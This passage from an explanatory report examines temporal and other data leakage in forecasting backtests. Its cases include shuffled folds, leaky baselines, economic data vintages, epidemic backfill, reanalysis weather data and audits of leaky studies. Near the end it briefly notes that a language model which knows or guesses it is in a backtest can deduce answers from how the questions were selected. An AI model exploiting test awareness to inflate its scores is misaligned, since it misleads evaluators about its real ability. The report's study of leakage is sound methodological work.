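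A less prominent result from the same study is easier to trust. With 50 passes over the training data, ten-fold cross-validation gave an RMSE of 1.85 when the folds were contiguous blocks and 1.67 when the rows were shuffled, with a standard deviation across runs of only 0.01 in each case. Both designs test practically every day in the record, so the drop of about 10% comes from the shuffling, probably because it puts the days on either side of each test day into the training data.

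### Backward-looking pre-processing on Greenland's lakes

Hossain and Gani found a much smaller effect in their Greenland experiment. They classified 1,000 lakes by how each one ended the season, using data up to each of 14 successive cutoff dates. At each date they compared conventional pre-processing, which uses interpolation, centred smoothing and season-wide statistics, with the backward-looking version. They scored both by macro-recall, which is the share of lakes identified correctly for each of the four outcomes, averaged over the outcomes, so guessing would score 25%.

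| Cutoff date | Backward-looking | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| 1 July | 66.1% | 66.4% |
| 1 September | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| 31 December | 94.9% | 94.4% |

These figures come from random folds. The backward-looking version was 3.4 points ahead in mid-May and, at worst, 1.2 points behind in mid-September. When Hossain and Gani instead held out one drainage basin at a time, it was ahead on nine of the 14 dates and never more than 1.3 points behind. The choice of pre-processing did not change when any outcome became recognisable.

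If the leak helped, the conventional version would do better. But the backward-looking version often did better, so much of the difference between them must come from chance or from one filter suiting the classifier better. The later data therefore seemed to add at most 1.3 points at any cutoff, and the usual effect was close to zero.

The task probably explains why. The classifier identifies which of four things happened to a lake over a season. A centred 12-day window includes data from about six days ahead, while the cutoff dates are about two weeks apart. The classifier summarises each series by how often certain short patterns occur in it, so a few altered days near the cutoff change its inputs only slightly. A model that forecast tomorrow's water level from the same smoothed columns could gain far more from the leakage.

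The same lake data had another leak, because lakes in one basin share weather and terrain, and random folds put these near-duplicates in both the training and the test data. Holding out whole basins reduced macro-recall from 52.4% to 44.5% on 1 May and from 73.8% to 68.8% on 15 July. This leak is spatial and does not involve later data, but its effect was several times larger than that of the pre-processing.

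Hossain and Gani also tested an existing classifier trained on complete seasons. Given only the data up to 1 May, its radar component identified 21% of lakes correctly, worse than guessing and 31 points below a model retrained for that date. Training on information that will be missing at the forecast origin can therefore make a model fail in use, even when the backward-looking version of the same task loses almost no accuracy.

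Gogas found a similar contrast between steps within one program. Filling missing values and clipping outliers inside each cross-validation fold, instead of once on all the training rows, changed the scores by 0.03 or less. Moving variable selection inside the folds, in the earlier pure-noise example, lowered the AUC by 0.35. A fill-in value is a single average that barely depends on the held-out rows and doesn't use the targets. Variable selection compares 120 predictors with the targets, including those of the validation folds, and keeps the predictors that happen to match them.

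### Decomposed river flows

Hydrologists have tested the practice of decomposing a whole record before splitting it. Du and colleagues warned that this gives falsely low errors, and found that the models made large errors in testing. Decomposing the training and validation periods separately prevents later information from leaking, but Zuo and colleagues found that it distorts the values at the ends of each period, which makes the forecasts less accurate.

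Comparing whole-record decomposition with separate decomposition exaggerates the effect of the leak, because separate decomposition also handles the end points poorly. Suppose a river-flow model has an RMSE of 50 cubic metres per second with whole-record decomposition, 90 with separate decomposition, and 75 with a better clean method that decomposes again at each date and trains on the distorted end points. The leak then accounts for 25 of the 40 units of difference, and poor handling of the end points accounts for the other 15.

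*Implementing a new fully stepwise decomposition-based sampling technique* (2023) tests a leak-free method of this kind on water levels, using two kinds of decomposition. It also reviews earlier studies in which a model with decomposition beat the same model without it. To judge such a gain, the tester needs a third run without decomposition. In the invented example, if the plain model has an RMSE of 75, decomposition has added nothing, and the apparent improvement from 75 to 50 comes entirely from leakage. If the plain model has an RMSE of 85, decomposition reduces the error by 10, not by the apparent 35.

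### Climate hindcasts and the average that includes the test years

Climate models often run too warm or too cold, so forecasters correct them before scoring. They subtract the model's average from its forecasts and the observed average from the observations, then compare the results. Many hindcast studies, which test models on past years, compute both averages over the same years they use for the test. Risbey and colleagues examined this practice with forecasts of El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, in *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* (2021). They concluded that many hindcast scores probably overestimate the skill that real forecasts can achieve, because the correction uses observations that no forecaster would have had at the time.

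The size of the effect depends on whether the model's bias is stable. Suppose its yearly errors scatter around the bias with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the test covers 20 years. Subtracting the mean error of those same 20 years gives an RMSE of 0.5 × √(1 − 1/20), or about 0.49 °C. A leak-free correction subtracts the mean error of the previous 20 years. If the bias has not changed, the RMSE is then 0.5 × √(1 + 1/20), or about 0.51 °C, so the leak lowers it by only 5%. If the bias has shifted by 0.4 °C between the two periods, the leak-free RMSE is 0.65 °C, a third higher than with the leak.

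Risbey and colleagues point out that this can also change which model looks best, because models' biases shift by different amounts. A model with a large but steady bias may be a better choice for real forecasts than one that scores slightly better in hindcasts but whose bias drifts.

### A baseline that copied the answers

The benchmark can also contain a leak. For hourly data with a daily cycle, a natural benchmark repeats the last 24 observed hours until the forecast ends. Programmers often shorten this to ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ₊ₕ₋₂₄, which takes the value from 24 hours before each target hour. That works for the first 24 hours. From hour 25 on, that value comes after the forecast origin, so the program copies an outcome that was unknown at that time.

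Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, found this mistake in their own code. In a 336-hour (14-day) forecast, 312 of the benchmark's outputs (93%) were copies of future observations. The benchmark still made errors whenever one day differed from the next, because each copied value was the actual value from the day before the target.

On ETTh2, a standard benchmark of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, the paper compares both versions with trained neural networks. The leaky version's mean squared error was 15% lower than the networks', and the correct version's was 6% higher. In terms of RMSE, the differences were about 8% and 3%. The leak therefore makes the networks look worse than repeating yesterday's values, although they were more accurate in this test. Neither result shows how good the networks can be, because the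 paper's main tests give them only the last 12 hourly observations, half a daily cycle.

The effect of the leak depends on the series. If every day is the same, both versions give identical forecasts. If the series is a random walk, the expected squared error grows in proportion to the time between the copied hour and the target hour. That time is always one day with the leak, but without it the time rises from one day to 14 over the forecast and averages 7.5 days, so the expected mean squared error is 7.5 times as large. ETTh2 lies between these extremes, with a weak daily cycle and a strong trend.

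Cakiroglu and colleagues noticed the mistake when they let the program choose how far back to copy. It chose a lag of two steps on every smooth series, which makes no sense for data with a daily cycle. With the leak, however, that lag gives the forecaster the true value from two steps before each target. This illustrates Li's point that tuning favours the settings that benefit most from a leak.

### Why the effect runs from negligible to decisive

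Part of the variation comes from how predictable the series is without any leak. Daily temperature has a standard deviation of 7.35 °C, so the clean LSTM, with an RMSE of 2.09 °C, explained about 92% of the variance. The leaky LSTM, with an RMSE of 1.68 °C, explained about 95%. Most readers would consider both models good, even though the leak removed 35% of the remaining squared error. If a leak removed the same proportion of squared error from forecasts of daily share returns, where an honest model might explain none of the variance, the explained variance would rise from 0% to 35%, and the forecasts would falsely appear very profitable.

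The effect of leakage also depends on the forecast horizon. The leaky copy uses no future values in a 24-hour forecast, but future values supply half its outputs at 48 hours, three-quarters at 96 hours and 93% at 336 hours. A programmer who checked the shortcut only on one-day forecasts would find no difference and might then use it for two-week forecasts. The effect can also depend on the type of model. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), larger pretrained models gained more from having seen the test data.

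Drift is probably the most important reason not to assume that leakage that was harmless in one dataset will be harmless in another. Shuffled cross-validation was the best of 11 methods on Cerqueira and colleagues' stationary series and one of the worst on the others. The hindcast correction is nearly harmless while a model's bias stays constant. In both cases, the leak is small when the later data resemble the earlier data, because they add little that the model could not have learnt from the past. When the series changes, the later data show how, and the leaky model gets its advantage in the period that is hardest to forecast. Past tests cannot rule this out, since a series that was stable for ten years may shift in the eleventh.

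Leakage can also change how models rank, even when its average effect is small. Suppose two models have clean RMSEs of 28.0 and 28.5 bicycles, and a leak lowers the first by 1% and the second by 4%. The leaky RMSEs are 27.7 and 27.4, so the shop's owner would choose the worse model.

Hossain and Gani concluded from their experiment that earlier classifications of completed seasons were not materially inflated. They still recommend using backward-looking steps from the start in any system that may later have to show when something became knowable. To check whether a shortcut is harmless on a new dataset, an analyst has to build a version without it and run both, and can then report the score from the clean version.

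## Replays with the data as they stood on the forecast date

Excluding every row after the forecast origin does not undo later corrections to earlier rows. Suppose the bicycle shop accepts returns for 60 days and subtracts them from the month of sale. On the evening of 31 March 2025, the file shows 330 sales for March. By the end of May, customers have returned 12 of those bicycles, and the file shows 318. A backtest run in January 2026 with 31 March 2025 as the origin gives the model 318, which reflects returns made in April and May.

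A replay avoids leakage from later data revisions by running the backtest with the version of the data that was available on each forecast date. This is possible only if someone kept the old versions.

### The vintage table

Croushore (2005), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, sets out US real output (total production adjusted for inflation) in a table with a row for each quarter and a column for each date on which a researcher could have looked the figures up. Some of the entries, in billions of dollars, are:

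| Quarter | Nov 1965 | Feb 1966 | May 1966 | Nov 2003 | Feb 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 Q1 | 306.4 | 306.4 | 306.4 | 1,481.7 | 1,570.5 |
| 1965 Q3 | 609.1 | 613.0 | 613.0 | 3,050.7 | 3,214.1 |
| 1965 Q4 | – | 621.7 | 624.4 | 3,123.6 | 3,291.8 |
| 1966 Q1 | – | – | 633.8 | 3,201.1 | 3,372.3 |
| 2003 Q3 | – | – | – | 9,797.2 | 10,493.1 |
| 2003 Q4 | – | – | – | – | 10,597.1 |

Each column contains the figures a forecaster had on that date, and each row shows how the figure for one quarter changed. Some cells are blank because figures are published with a delay. In mid-November 1965, the latest available figure was for the third quarter, which had ended six weeks earlier.

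The large jumps between the 1966 and 2003 columns come mainly from changes of base year, the year whose prices statisticians use to remove inflation. Using growth rates removes most of that effect but leaves the other revisions. The annual rate of output growth in the last quarter of 1965 is 5.8% when calculated from the February 1966 column, 7.6% from the May 1966 column, and 9.9% from the November 2003 column.

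Both figures in a growth rate have to come from the same column. Dividing the first published figure for 2003 Q4 (10,597.1) by the first published figure for 2003 Q3 (9,797.2) gives an annual growth rate of 37%, because the base year changed between the two releases. Taking both figures from the February 2004 column gives 4.0%. Joining first releases into one long series produces this error at every change of base year.

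### Running the replay

1. Decide which release counts as the truth, before computing any score.
2. At origin t, load the newest vintage of every series that was public by t. If the archive has only occasional snapshots, use the last one before t, even if a later one is closer.
3. Leave the blanks at the end of each series blank. Series have different delays, so one may end in September and another in October.
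4. Compute growth rates, averages and other features from that vintage alone. Then tune, fit and forecast as in any rolling-origin backtest.
5. Store the forecast, move to the next origin and load its vintage.
6. Score all the stored forecasts against the release chosen in step 1.

Step 3 changes what the forecast horizon means. In mid-November 1965, the latest output figure was for the third quarter, so a forecast for the current quarter was already one quarter ahead.

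The right choice in step 1 depends on what the forecast is for. Croushore argues that forecasters on Wall Street, who try to predict the number the government will announce, should be scored against the first release. Someone who wants to know how the economy really did may prefer the latest figures, but these include changes of definition that no forecaster could have anticipated. In 1996, for example, the US government changed how it weights prices in real output. Until then, forecasters had kept predicting the old measure, although the government would never publish it for the periods they were forecasting. A compromise is to use the last vintage before each overhaul, or the value one year later. The Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files* list the first, second and third releases of each figure, so a tester can try several choices and see whether the ranking of the models changes.

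The tester can take all the training rows from the vintage available on the forecast date, or take each row from the vintage of its own date. Neither design leaks. Within a single vintage, the older figures have been revised for years while the newest are fresh, so the model learns mostly from revised figures and then forecasts from fresh ones. Taking each row from its own vintage makes every row as little revised as the forecast row. This matches the conditions of use better, but it needs a complete archive and care with changes of base year. Croushore also cites work by Harrison, Kapetanios and Yates that found forecasts may improve if the model ignores the most recent, least revised data when it estimates its coefficients.

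### The leading indicators and the recession of 1973

The US Commerce Department used to publish a monthly index of leading indicators, which combined series such as new orders, housing permits and share prices that tend to turn before the economy does. In the department's last version, from November 1995, the index falls before every recession it covers.

In the December 1989 vintage of the Commerce Department's index of leading indicators, the index falls in time to signal the recession that began in November 1973. In the September 1974 vintage, which a forecaster had ten months into the recession, the index rises fairly steadily through August 1974. Croushore finds no warning in any earlier vintage either. Corrected data explain part of the difference, but more of it comes from changes the Commerce Department made to the index's construction after the index had missed the recession. Some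 of the 1989 version's apparent ability to predict the recession therefore comes from revisions made by people who knew it had happened.

Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, tested the index in real time. Their related chapter, *Turning point prediction with the composite leading index* (1991), describes a dataset of more than 70,000 entries, with every preliminary, revised and final value of the index since it began in 1968. The revised index improved forecasts of industrial production, but the index as published at the time did not. Croushore sums up their conclusion as the index "does not lead and it does not indicate". Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that changes in its components were responsible.

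McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Both worked for the Conference Board, the business research group that took over the index in the 1990s. They extended the archive to 407 monthly vintages, ending in October 2002, and forecast growth in a broader economic measure that combines employment, income, sales and industrial production. For each of 36 combinations of horizon, number of lags and growth period, they compared a model that used only past values of this measure with one that also used the leading index. The table gives the average mean squared error, multiplied by 100,000.

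| Forecast period and version of the index | Without the index | With the revised index | With the index as it stood at the time | Combinations in which the real-time index did not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–2002, as published | 8.03 | 5.31 (−34%) | 7.39 (−8%) | 3 of 36 |
| 1968–1988, as published | 10.94 | 6.88 (−37%) | 10.11 (−8%) | 7 of 36 |
| 1989–2002, as published | 3.72 | 2.97 (−20%) | 3.34 (−10%) | 2 of 36 |
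| 1989–2002, components chosen in 1989 | 3.71 | 3.18 (−14%) | 3.78 (+2%) | 18 of 36 |
| 1989–2002, components chosen in 1996 | 3.74 | 3.19 (−15%) | 3.30 (−12%) | 6 of 36 |

The index helped in real time, but over the full period about three-quarters of its apparent benefit came from revisions. The replay was also a stricter test of the index than live use would have been, because McGuckin and Ozyildirim used revised data for the broad measure throughout, including its past values. This gave the model without the index an advantage that no forecaster had.

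The last two rows bear on whether the 1996 list of components owes its success to hindsight about earlier years. In real-time forecasts for 1989–1996, the two lists did about equally well, cutting the error by 16% and 17%. The 1989 list did worse over the longer period because it stopped working after 1996. McGuckin and Ozyildirim found little evidence that the index's maintainers had chosen components to fit past recessions, and they attribute most changes to better or discontinued data. They concede that selection by hindsight can't be ruled out, and that the 1996 list removed two false alarms from the historical record.

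They also reproduced Diebold and Rudebusch's negative result when they used the same kind of model, which predicts monthly levels or one-month changes in industrial production. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from the choice of model and target. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) found that the leading index did help to forecast growth in industrial production in real time, but for the broad measure that McGuckin and Ozyildirim used, simple models without the index were not significantly less accurate.

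### The Philadelphia archive

For years, each economist who wanted to run a replay had to piece together the old figures. Croushore and a colleague, Tom Stark, began a general archive at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in the early 1990s. Researchers kept presenting models that beat the bank's survey of professional forecasters, but they had tested those models on data that agencies had revised many times since the professionals made their forecasts.

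*A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) describes the eight years of work it took to build an archive of economic data as they stood on past dates. Student interns typed in figures from old publications. The hardest part was finding out which figures were public on a given day, because the publications did not always give the release dates of revisions. The archive holds a snapshot from the middle of every quarter since November 1965. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* now offers complete vintage histories with monthly updates.

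The revisions are often large. The government first estimated growth in the first quarter of 1977 at an annual rate of 5.2%. The estimate was as high as 9.6% in the 1981 and 1982 vintages, and 4.9% by the early 2000s. Money and Banking's *GDP* (2018), a commentary by economists, puts the average change from first to latest estimate at 1.3 percentage points in either direction, with larger changes when a recession is starting or ending. Revisions also change long averages, such as the five-year growth rate for 1979–1984, which was 1.9% a year in the 1995 vintage and 2.5% in the 2001 vintage.

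A data revision can change a forecast by altering the latest inputs, the model's estimated coefficients, or the model itself, for example by changing how many lags a selection criterion picks. To see the combined effect, Stark and Croushore kept the model type and sample period fixed and forecast the same quarter again from every later vintage of the data. For the last quarter of 1975, the growth forecasts ranged from 4.89% to 10.68%.

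Such differences need not make forecasts worse on average. Every quarter from November 1965, Croushore and Stark predicted average output growth over the next four quarters from growth over the previous four. They ran the procedure once with the data vintage from each forecast date and once with the August 1999 vintage throughout. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points.

| Release used as the truth | Vintage of each origin | August 1999 vintage |
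|---|---|---|
| August 1999 vintage | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| Value one year after the forecast period | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Last vintage before the next overhaul | 2.80 | 2.85 |

The revised data gave no advantage, even when the goal was to predict the revised figures. This may be because output growth is so hard to predict that the revisions hardly matter. If the revisions added an independent error of 0.5 points to each forecast, an RMSE of 2.38 would rise only to 2.43. Choosing a different release as the truth changed the RMSE by up to 0.45, far more than the choice of inputs did. Over separate five-year spans, though, the RMSEs from the two sets of inputs differed by around 0.2.

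Stark and Croushore ran later experiments for *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2002) and warn that error measures can be "deceptively lower" on the latest data. According to Croushore's summary, the revised data produced clearly better inflation forecasts, over the full period and in parts of it, while for output the direction of the difference varied by period. Inflation forecasts may be more sensitive to the choice of data because inflation is more persistent, so an error in the latest figure carries over into the forecast.

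Data revisions also affect forecasts of levels more than forecasts of growth rates. If a revision raises two successive quarters by the same percentage, both levels change but the growth between them does not. Howrey (1996), whom Croushore cites, found that using real-time data quadrupled the variance of forecast errors for the level of output but changed it by only about 5% for output growth.

The most serious effect is on claims that one series predicts another. Croushore reviews several that weakened or disappeared in a replay. Measures of the money supply seemed to predict output on the latest data, but lost most of their predictive power on real-time data. The output gap, an estimate of how far the economy is above or below its sustainable level, predicted inflation well only when economists computed it from later data. Evidence that economic models could forecast the yen and the Deutschmark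 against the dollar depended heavily on which vintage of the data was used.

### Epidemic data with two dates

Health data change faster than economic data. A patient may see a doctor on Monday, but the insurance claim may reach a database days or weeks later, so the count for Monday keeps growing. Epidemiologists call this backfill. It makes counts for the most recent days look too low, so a real-time chart can show a decline while infections are rising.

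Since April 2020, the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University has published a database of COVID-19 signals that makes replays possible. Every record carries two dates, the day the events happened and the day the group issued that value (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021, *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*). A correction adds a new record and leaves the old one in place, so a tester can request the data as of 28 September 2020 and get what a forecaster would have had that day. If the tester gives no such date, the database returns the latest version without any warning, and the backtest runs on revised data.

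McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, used the database to test five extra signals. Three came from medical insurance claims, one from a survey on Facebook, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste. They forecast the seven-day average of new cases per 100,000 people in each of 306 US hospital regions, 7 to 21 days ahead, from June to December 2020. The basic model used the current case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. The researchers refitted it every day on the latest 21 days, with and without each signal, using that day's vintage. Claims data arrived three to five days late and had large but regular revisions. Survey data arrived after two days and hardly changed. Case counts arrived after one day, but their revisions were erratic. In the region around Charlotte, North Carolina,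 a spike remained in the data until a correction on 19 October removed it.

All the models had better weighted interval scores than a no-change forecast, but by no more than about 20%, and by about 10% at the longest horizons. This score evaluates a whole range of predicted values, and lower is better. Repeating the work with finalised data made the results look up to 10% better than they had with vintages. This bias can be as large as the models' whole advantage at the longest horizons.

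Finalised data also changed which signals looked useful. Two of the claims signals measure the share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms, using different companies' records. On finalised data, they performed about equally and clearly better than the basic model. On vintages, the one with heavier backfill was no better than the basic model for forecasting cases. An agency that relied on the finalised test could have paid for a signal that would not help.

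The Google signal had no true vintages before September 2020, when Google began publishing it, and it was always at least a week late that year. McDonald and colleagues used its final values with no delay because they reasoned that Google had no reason to revise them and could in principle publish faster. Their backtest therefore measures how useful the signal could be if Google published it immediately. It was the only signal that improved the average forecast while cases were rising, but a health department in 2020 could not have used it without a delay.

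Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of lead in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*. An association lead means that the indicator moved before the disease in past data. A predictive lead means that adding the indicator improves forecasts on data the model has not seen. An operational lead is a predictive lead that remains after accounting for delays and other conditions of live use. For example, an indicator that runs two weeks ahead of hospital admissions but takes one week to arrive has an operational lead of one week. Mellor and colleagues recommend that researchers report the delays and the size of the revisions for both the indicator and the disease data, and analyse real-time versions of the data where these exist.

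Without an archive, a tester can still reproduce the reporting delay. Mellor and colleagues cite a Colorado study that removed the latest four days of wastewater measurements to allow for processing time. McDonald and colleagues could have shifted the Google signal by a week in the same way. This method accounts for late publication but not revisions, so it suits series that rarely change after release.

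### Forecasting the revisions

If backfill follows a pattern, a model can learn to correct for it. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-RF, a method that predicts what a new figure will be after a fixed number of days, such as 60 for insurance claims. On any given date, it trains only on figures that have already had that long to settle. It learns how their early versions related to the settled ones, accounting for the day of the week, the current level of disease and the size of recent revisions, and applies that relation to the newest figures.

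The first release of the share of insurance claims involving COVID-19 differed from the settled value by about 57% on average, and Delphi-RF cut this error to between 15% and 17%. For the share of antigen tests that were positive, it cut the error from about 14% to 6–7%. The improvement shrinks as the figures mature, because less error remains to correct.

Waiting longer than 60 days would bring the target closer to the final value, but it would make the training data older. During the Omicron wave in the winter of 2021–22, reporting systems came under strain, revision patterns changed abruptly, and the method did worse. Tang and colleagues left out periods of prolonged reporting trouble in the claims and antigen data. A forecaster at the time would have had to work through those periods, so the published errors are probably somewhat too low.

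### When finalised data are a deliberate choice

Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, knew about these problems but still used finalised data. They tested whether reported cases help to forecast daily hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts. They gave every model the data as they stood on 26 July 2022, including counts for the day of the forecast, although a real forecaster would have had one to three fewer days of data. They wanted to compare the models under ideal conditions, as if final data were available immediately.

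Even so, case data did not consistently improve the forecasts. Models that used cases by report date were about as accurate as models that used admissions alone. Models that used cases by test date were more accurate in many weeks, but they predicted a continued surge in January 2022, just as the Omicron wave peaked, and were the least accurate overall. Reich and colleagues reason that if a signal does not help when the model has its final values, it will be even harder to use in real time.

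This logic makes finalised data acceptable for a negative result, but hospitals' figures also change after release, so the model without cases benefited from the final data too. In live use, it might have lost more accuracy than the model with cases by date of report, whose case counts in Massachusetts were complete on the forecast date in January 2022. The argument is stronger for cases by date of test, because those counts take longer to complete. For a positive result, finalised data can show only what a signal might achieve at best.

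### Weather forecasts that start from a reanalysis

A weather forecast starts from an analysis, which estimates the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment by combining observations with an earlier forecast. Many AI weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that reconstructs decades of past weather with a single method. ERA5 can use observations that arrived late or that agencies later reprocessed, so it resembles finalised data.

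ERA5 also fits observations in 12-hour windows, which run from 09:00 to 21:00 and from 21:00 to 09:00 universal time. The state for noon therefore depends on observations made up to nine hours later. A six-hour forecast started from that state predicts the weather at 18:00 from a starting point that already reflects measurements made at 18:00. The advantage should matter most at short horizons and fade over a ten-day forecast.

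The European Centre's own forecasts also include observations from up to about three hours after their nominal start. That is legitimate, because the centre waits for these observations before it runs the forecast. To give GraphCast, the AI model it published in 2023, the same allowance, Google DeepMind started its test forecasts at 06:00 and 18:00, when the ERA5 window also extends only three hours past the start.

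WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark for AI weather models, includes versions of some models that start from ECMWF's archived operational analysis instead of ERA5. The archived analysis is the closest equivalent to a data vintage, since a forecaster would have used it on the day.

The choice of reference data also matters, because ERA5 and the operational analysis differ slightly even for the same moment. The centre's forecast, if scored against ERA5, has an error from the start. The GraphCast team avoided this by scoring its own model against ERA5 and the centre's model against the centre's analyses. For live use, the team also trained a version further on operational data, to match the starting points it would receive.

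## Audits of published studies, question sets and search tools

Researchers who run a forecast with and without leakage, or replay it on old data vintages, are usually testing their own work. Auditors inspect other people's published papers, code, test questions or search results to find out how common leakage is. They have found it almost everywhere they looked, but most audits only count errors, which gives little indication of how much the scores would change if the errors were fixed.

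### Published papers

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews of machine-learning studies from 17 fields. All 22 had found leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly than forecasters do, as any misleading link between inputs and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Examples include testing a model on patients who are also in its training data and predicting high blood pressure from whether a patient takes drugs for it. Temporal leakage, one of their eight types, is training on data from after the test period.

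Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 41 reviews in 30 fields and 648 papers affected by leakage as of its May 2024 update. Only four of the reviews name temporal leakage.

| Field | Papers reviewed | Papers with errors | Errors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 58 | 11 | Temporal leakage |
| IT operations | 9 | 3 | Temporal leakage |
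| Political science | 12 | 4 | Temporal leakage and two others |
| Law | 171 | 156 | Temporal leakage and two others |

The list does not show which errors each paper in the last two fields had, so the number with identified temporal leakage is somewhere between 16 and 174. The total of 648 is not a count of bad forecasts.

No one can calculate an overall error rate from the 648 papers, because 21 of the 41 reviews give only the number of flawed papers, not the number examined. In the other 20, the share of papers with errors ranges from 15% to 100%. Reviewers probably also choose fields where they already suspect errors. Kapoor and Narayanan call their 2023 count a lower bound, because fields use different words for the same error and most reviewers read the papers but not the code. In their AI Snake Oil newsletter article *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they guess that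 the later total of 648 is a vast underestimate. They also suspect that medical fields dominate the list because medical researchers check one another's work more.

Kapoor and Narayanan's own study of civil-war prediction shows the importance of reading the code. Their search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, tested on held-out data and shared all their code and data. They found errors in four of the 12, none of them visible from the text. Only those four claimed that complex models were much better than logistic regression. After the errors were corrected, the complex models had no substantial advantage. In one paper, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

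The error rate of four in 12 applies only to papers with public code, and nobody knows whether the rate is higher or lower in the rest. Errors also seem to be spread unevenly. If surprising results are more likely to be published, and leakage produces surprising results, then leakage will be more common among a field's most striking claims.

Most reviews identify an error without measuring its size. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) measured how much that size can vary, using a standard dataset of telephone customers, few of whom cancel their contracts. Analysts often correct for this kind of imbalance, and many do so before splitting the data. Creating artificial cancelling customers by blending similar real ones before the split, rather than after it, raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 13.1 percentage points. About 36% of the artificial customers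 were blends that included test customers. Giving the rare cases more weight before the split had no such effect. The task is not a time-ordered forecast, but the lesson also applies to backtests. A reviewer who read only that the analyst had "balanced the data before splitting" would record the same error in both cases, despite their different effects on the score.

### Public code

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, built a program that checks code for leakage without running it. It traces each dataset from the file to the model and separates operations that treat each row alone, such as deleting a column, from those that combine rows, such as computing a mean. If a combined value depends on test rows and reaches the training data, the program reports a leak. It also reports test rows that reappear in training, and test data that the analyst has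 used more than once with no untouched data left for a final score.

They ran the program on 107,603 public notebooks (documents that mix code and results) from the code-sharing site GitHub, and it flagged 29.6%. Repeated use of the test data was the most common problem, at 18.5%, followed by joint pre-processing at 12.3%. The program flagged 16.2% of tutorials and 33.0% of homework assignments.

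To check the program, one author searched 100 notebooks by hand and consulted a second author wherever the program and the hand search disagreed. They found leakage in 40 of the notebooks. The program caught 40 of 59 individual problems and raised one false alarm, so the true share of notebooks with leakage is probably nearer 40% than 30%. The hand labels were wrong at first in seven notebooks, which suggests that human reviewers also miss a good deal of leakage.

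For forecasting, the main limitation is that Yang and colleagues excluded incorrect time-series splits. A notebook that shuffles ten years of daily sales, then trains and tests correctly on the shuffled rows, would pass their program's check. The program cannot detect that the rows are dates, or that a column became available a month late. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much the leaks changed any score, and many of the notebooks are practice exercises that nobody relies on.

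### Trading agents

*Agentic Trading* reviews 185 studies, 80 of which scored a language-model agent's trades in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. Fifty of those 80 report a time-ordered split between earlier and later data. The reviewers recorded missing or unclear descriptions as unknown, so the other 30 may have used such a split without describing it clearly.

The share was 2 of 19 among studies from the first search, which ended on 9 March 2026, and 48 of 61 among those from a second search, which covered the following months. These figures can't establish whether researchers became more careful, because the first search covered several databases and the second only one, and the reviewers rechecked some of their coding for the first group but read the second group once.

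A trading backtest also needs more than a correct split. Only 48 of the 80 studies report how they handled companies that later disappeared. If a backtest that starts in 2015 trades only companies that still exist in 2026, it uses later information, because its list leaves out companies that went bankrupt in between.

### Questions whose answers follow from their selection

Testers usually backtest language models on questions whose answers are now known. They take a question from a forecasting site such as Metaculus and choose a forecast origin, often the day the question opened. The model receives the question, the rules for deciding the answer and sometimes news articles from before the origin. It returns a probability, which the tester compares with the outcome, usually using the Brier score. The model's training cutoff must come before the origin, or its training data may contain the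 answer.

Testing only on resolved questions can give answers away. In the earlier example of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the question's presence in a 2025 test implied "no", because nobody could yet have confirmed a "yes". When a question is whether something will happen before a deadline, its presence usually implies "yes". One published set includes the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. By 2024, "yes" was the only answer anyone could have confirmed, because "no" cannot be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage, and it can arise whenever the possible answers to a question become known at different times.

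Paleka and colleagues checked two question sets for questions that needed no forecasting because they had resolved early. Such questions made up at least 3.8% of the set compiled by Halawi and colleagues, whose questions had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and at least 10% of the other set, whose questions had resolved by August 2024.

Deducing some of the answers has a limited effect on a model's average score. If a model with a Brier score of 0.20 deduces the answers to 10% of the questions perfectly, its score improves to 0.18. A model can deduce them only if it knows or guesses that it is in a backtest and roughly when the backtest is being run. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that such flaws inflated any published claim. A flaw that helps every model equally would leave the ranking unchanged, but models may differ in how well they exploit it.

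The proposed fix is to keep a question only if the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test. In January 2026, the bicycle shop's owner could ask whether the shop would sell 5,000 bicycles by the end of 2025, but not whether it would do so by the end of 2027, even if it had already sold that many. This rule shrinks the question set, when resolved questions are already scarce. It also removes questions with distant deadlines, so the test measures mostly short-range forecasting.

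### Questions written from later news

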